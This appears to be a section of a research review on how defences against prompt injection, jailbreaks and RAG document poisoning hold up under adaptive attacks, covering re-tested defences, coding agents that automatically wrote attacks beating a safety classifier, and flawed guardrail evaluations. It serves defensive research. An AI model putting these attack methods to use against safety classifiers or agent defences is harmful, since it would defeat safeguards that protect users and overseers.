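In much of the published follow-up, other groups test new attacks on the same defences, and their findings mostly support the 2025 results. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports that a white-box attack on Data Sentinel succeeded every time, whereas standard evaluations had given a success rate of 0%. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) ran five attacks on RPO and measured success rates of 82% to 100% with the full query budget, compared with 91% to 100% without a defence.

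The most instructive re-test is in *SecOPD* (2026), which compares three attacks on MetaSecAlign using the SEP benchmark. A fixed set of attacks succeeded in 28.9% of cases, a basic adaptive attack in 5.5%, and an attacker trained against the defended model in 94.0%, compared with 97.9% for the undefended model. An attack that adapts to a defence should do at least as well as one that doesn't, so the 5.5% suggested that the basic adaptive attack was too weak. An evaluator who ran only the first two could have claimed to have tested the defence adaptively and still missed most of the failures. *SecOPD* also proposes a new defence, against which the trained attacker succeeded in only 9.0% of cases. That is much better than MetaSecAlign's result under the same strong test, but the figure comes from the people who proposed the defence.

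Other re-tests produced lower figures. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured success rates of up to 50.0% against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a small model, even though it used 40 cases selected because the model was vulnerable to them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) re-tested the 80 AgentDojo cases from the 2025 study. An existing attack tool broke two of them, and the researchers' own adaptive attacker broke six within 25 queries. Newer models may well resist better, but 25 queries is also far fewer than 800. The researchers also found that measured resistance fell as they used stronger models to write the attacks, so today's results may overstate how well a model will resist better attackers.

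Some researchers now attack the defences they propose. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for systems that look up documents before answering, where an attacker may have planted false ones. It has three layers, which screen documents as they arrive, rank them by trust, and compare the answers of three language models. The defence cut the success rate of a published attack on a collection of 2.7 million passages from 79% to 1%. The team then designed an attack against it. All 500 documents they tested got past the first layer, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence. The later layers did not help because they all relied on the same planted documents. Agreement between the three models reached 0.96 while attack success was close to 99%.

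### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

AutoAttack was valuable as a standard test because it was fixed, so everyone measured the same thing. A fixed suite may become outdated faster when AI agents can write new attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), a team gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published white-box attacks on language models, their results, and a script that scored new attacks under a fixed computing budget. The agents proposed an algorithm, ran it, looked at the result and tried again, with little or no human help.

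The script scored each algorithm by its token-forcing loss,

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where x is the full input, including the attacker's text, and t₁, t₂, … are the tokens of an answer that the attacker has chosen. The loss is low when the model is likely to give exactly that answer.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best new method got past it on 80% of 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method. A second run by an independent agent reached 75% with a quite different algorithm. The team also had agents develop attacks on three unrelated models, using random strings as the target answers. The best of these attacks succeeded in all 50 test cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier method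 after automatic tuning.

Those 18 points reflect a failure of optimisation in the strict sense, because the objective stayed the same and a better search found successes that more than 30 published methods had missed. In the safeguard results, however, the best earlier method reached a lower loss than the best new one on the single request used for development (0.02 against 0.13), but a much higher loss on unseen requests (0.91 against 0.23). Reducing the earlier method's development loss further would not have made it a better attack.

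The agents still depended on human work. Most of their progress came from combining and tuning parts of existing attacks, and without the library, Claude Opus 4.6's best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. The task also suited them because it had a clear number to minimise. Breaking an unfamiliar defence is harder. In a later version of AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues report that their strongest group of agents broke 37% of the real image defences. The *Claudini* team still want automated search to be the minimum standard for testing a defence. This would keep the test up to date, but papers that used it at different times would face different attacks. Running a fixed suite of attacks as well would keep their results comparable.

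### Refusals credited to the wrong part

A stronger attack cannot correct an evaluation that gives the defence information it would never have in use. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails, separate models that check a request before it reaches the main model. The guardrail may block a request, or the main model may decline it. Published safety figures usually add these refusals together and credit the guardrail with all of them.

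The two are easy to separate, because a guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message and the main model never sees it. The guardrail's share of the refusals is

share = blocked by guardrail / (blocked by guardrail + refused by model).

The team tested one text-only guardrail in front of two models that accept text and images, using 100 harmful requests in each setting. In some settings, they encoded the requests to disguise them.

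| What the guardrail read | Blocked by guardrail | Refused by model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, with the request inside an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoded one | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The third setting could not occur in real use, because if a defence could read the plain request, the attacker's encoding would already have failed. The attack success rate was 1% in that setting and 25% to 48% when the guardrail read what the attacker had sent, yet a results table would normally describe both results in the same way.

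Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with ECSO, a defence that describes an image in words and then checks the answer again. In one test it seemed to cut attack success by 63 points. When they scored it on the text the attacker had actually sent, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant. They traced the error to the published evaluation code, which stores only one version of each prompt and so can't distinguish the attacker's text from the original request. Four other published test programs had the same gap, and researchers who reused such code unchanged would have reproduced the error.

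No optimiser would have exposed this flaw, because the evaluation would have given the defence the undisguised request however well an attack disguised it. Counting each component's blocks separately and checking what each component receives does expose it. The guardrail's share of the blocks shows which component refused, not how much harm the guardrail prevented. If the main model would have declined every request anyway, a guardrail with a 99% share adds no safety. The undefended model therefore has to be part of the test, as it had to be with GPT-5 Mini.

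### What a guarantee could mean for text

For images, a solver can detect that it has reached a stationary point. The nearest equivalent for text is a string that no single token swap can improve. Checking this for 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about two million runs of the model, roughly eight times as many as a whole GCG attack. Even then, a better string might differ in two or more places. Proving that a string is the global optimum would require ruling out up to 10¹⁰⁰ strings. Exact solvers for images avoid checking most cases individually by bounding them in groups, but they can only handle networks that are tiny compared with a language model.

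Either guarantee would apply to the token-forcing loss, which is not consistent. A model can give the forbidden help in words the attacker did not choose, so the attack succeeds while the loss stays high. It can also begin with the chosen words and then refuse. Using a judge's score as the objective creates a different problem, because a perfect optimiser would find whatever text the judge overrates most. A fairly ordinary optimiser found the repetition trick against StruQ, and a stronger one would exploit such errors more thoroughly.

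Exposing the weaknesses of most of the twelve defences did not require a better optimiser. When the original test used a fixed list of prompts, with no search for new attacks, a few dozen queries of trial and error were often enough.

Robustness can be proved when the threat model sets a countable limit on the attacker. Mohanty and colleagues describe RobustRAG, a defence that produces an answer from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers. Suppose a simple version uses a majority vote, and eight of ten documents lead to one answer while two lead to another. Each document that an attacker replaces can move at most one vote. After two replacements the count is at worst 6 to 4 and the answer stands, but a third could make it 5 to 5. The answer is therefore certain to survive two corrupted documents, whatever they contain. The number of corrupted documents limits the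 attack as ε does for images, and in both cases the proof covers only the stability of the answer, which may have been wrong to begin with. The method suits short factual answers better than long ones, which are harder to count as votes.

The proof depends on the model reading each document separately. In TriShieldRAG, the three models read the same documents together. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the defence to hold if fewer than half the documents were false, but the measured limit on their main test set was about a fifth.

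Randomised smoothing needs a measure of distance between inputs. For text, this could be the number of changed words, but that count would have little relevance to an attacker who writes the whole email. A proof may also rest on an assumption that attackers can violate. The title of the paper that introduced MELON calls it a "provable defense", but according to Nasr and colleagues, the method implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing a hidden prompt.

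The firmest guarantees so far come from limiting what the system around the model can do. If an agent fixes its list of actions before it reads an email, nothing in the email can add an action. This holds for every possible text, so establishing it requires neither a search for attacks nor a measure of distance between texts. However, the email's contents may still be false, and the agent can't do tasks that require it to read something before deciding what to do. Under Meta's looser *Agents Rule of Two*, an agent without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. Meta says this reduces the severity of the risks "deterministically". Willison supports the rule but pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even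 without access to private data. Meta then changed its label for the permitted pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ordinary program code can also check what a model produces. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence configurations meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were a random sample of everything attackers might try, the leak rate would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. They were not, so the result shows only that these particular attacks failed.

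Defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model need the same scrutiny, because their implementations may not match their design and attackers may be able to influence the labels that a policy relies on. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for them in which the attacker knows the policy and optimises against it. According to the paper, nobody yet knew whether such defences would hold against a strong attack of this kind.
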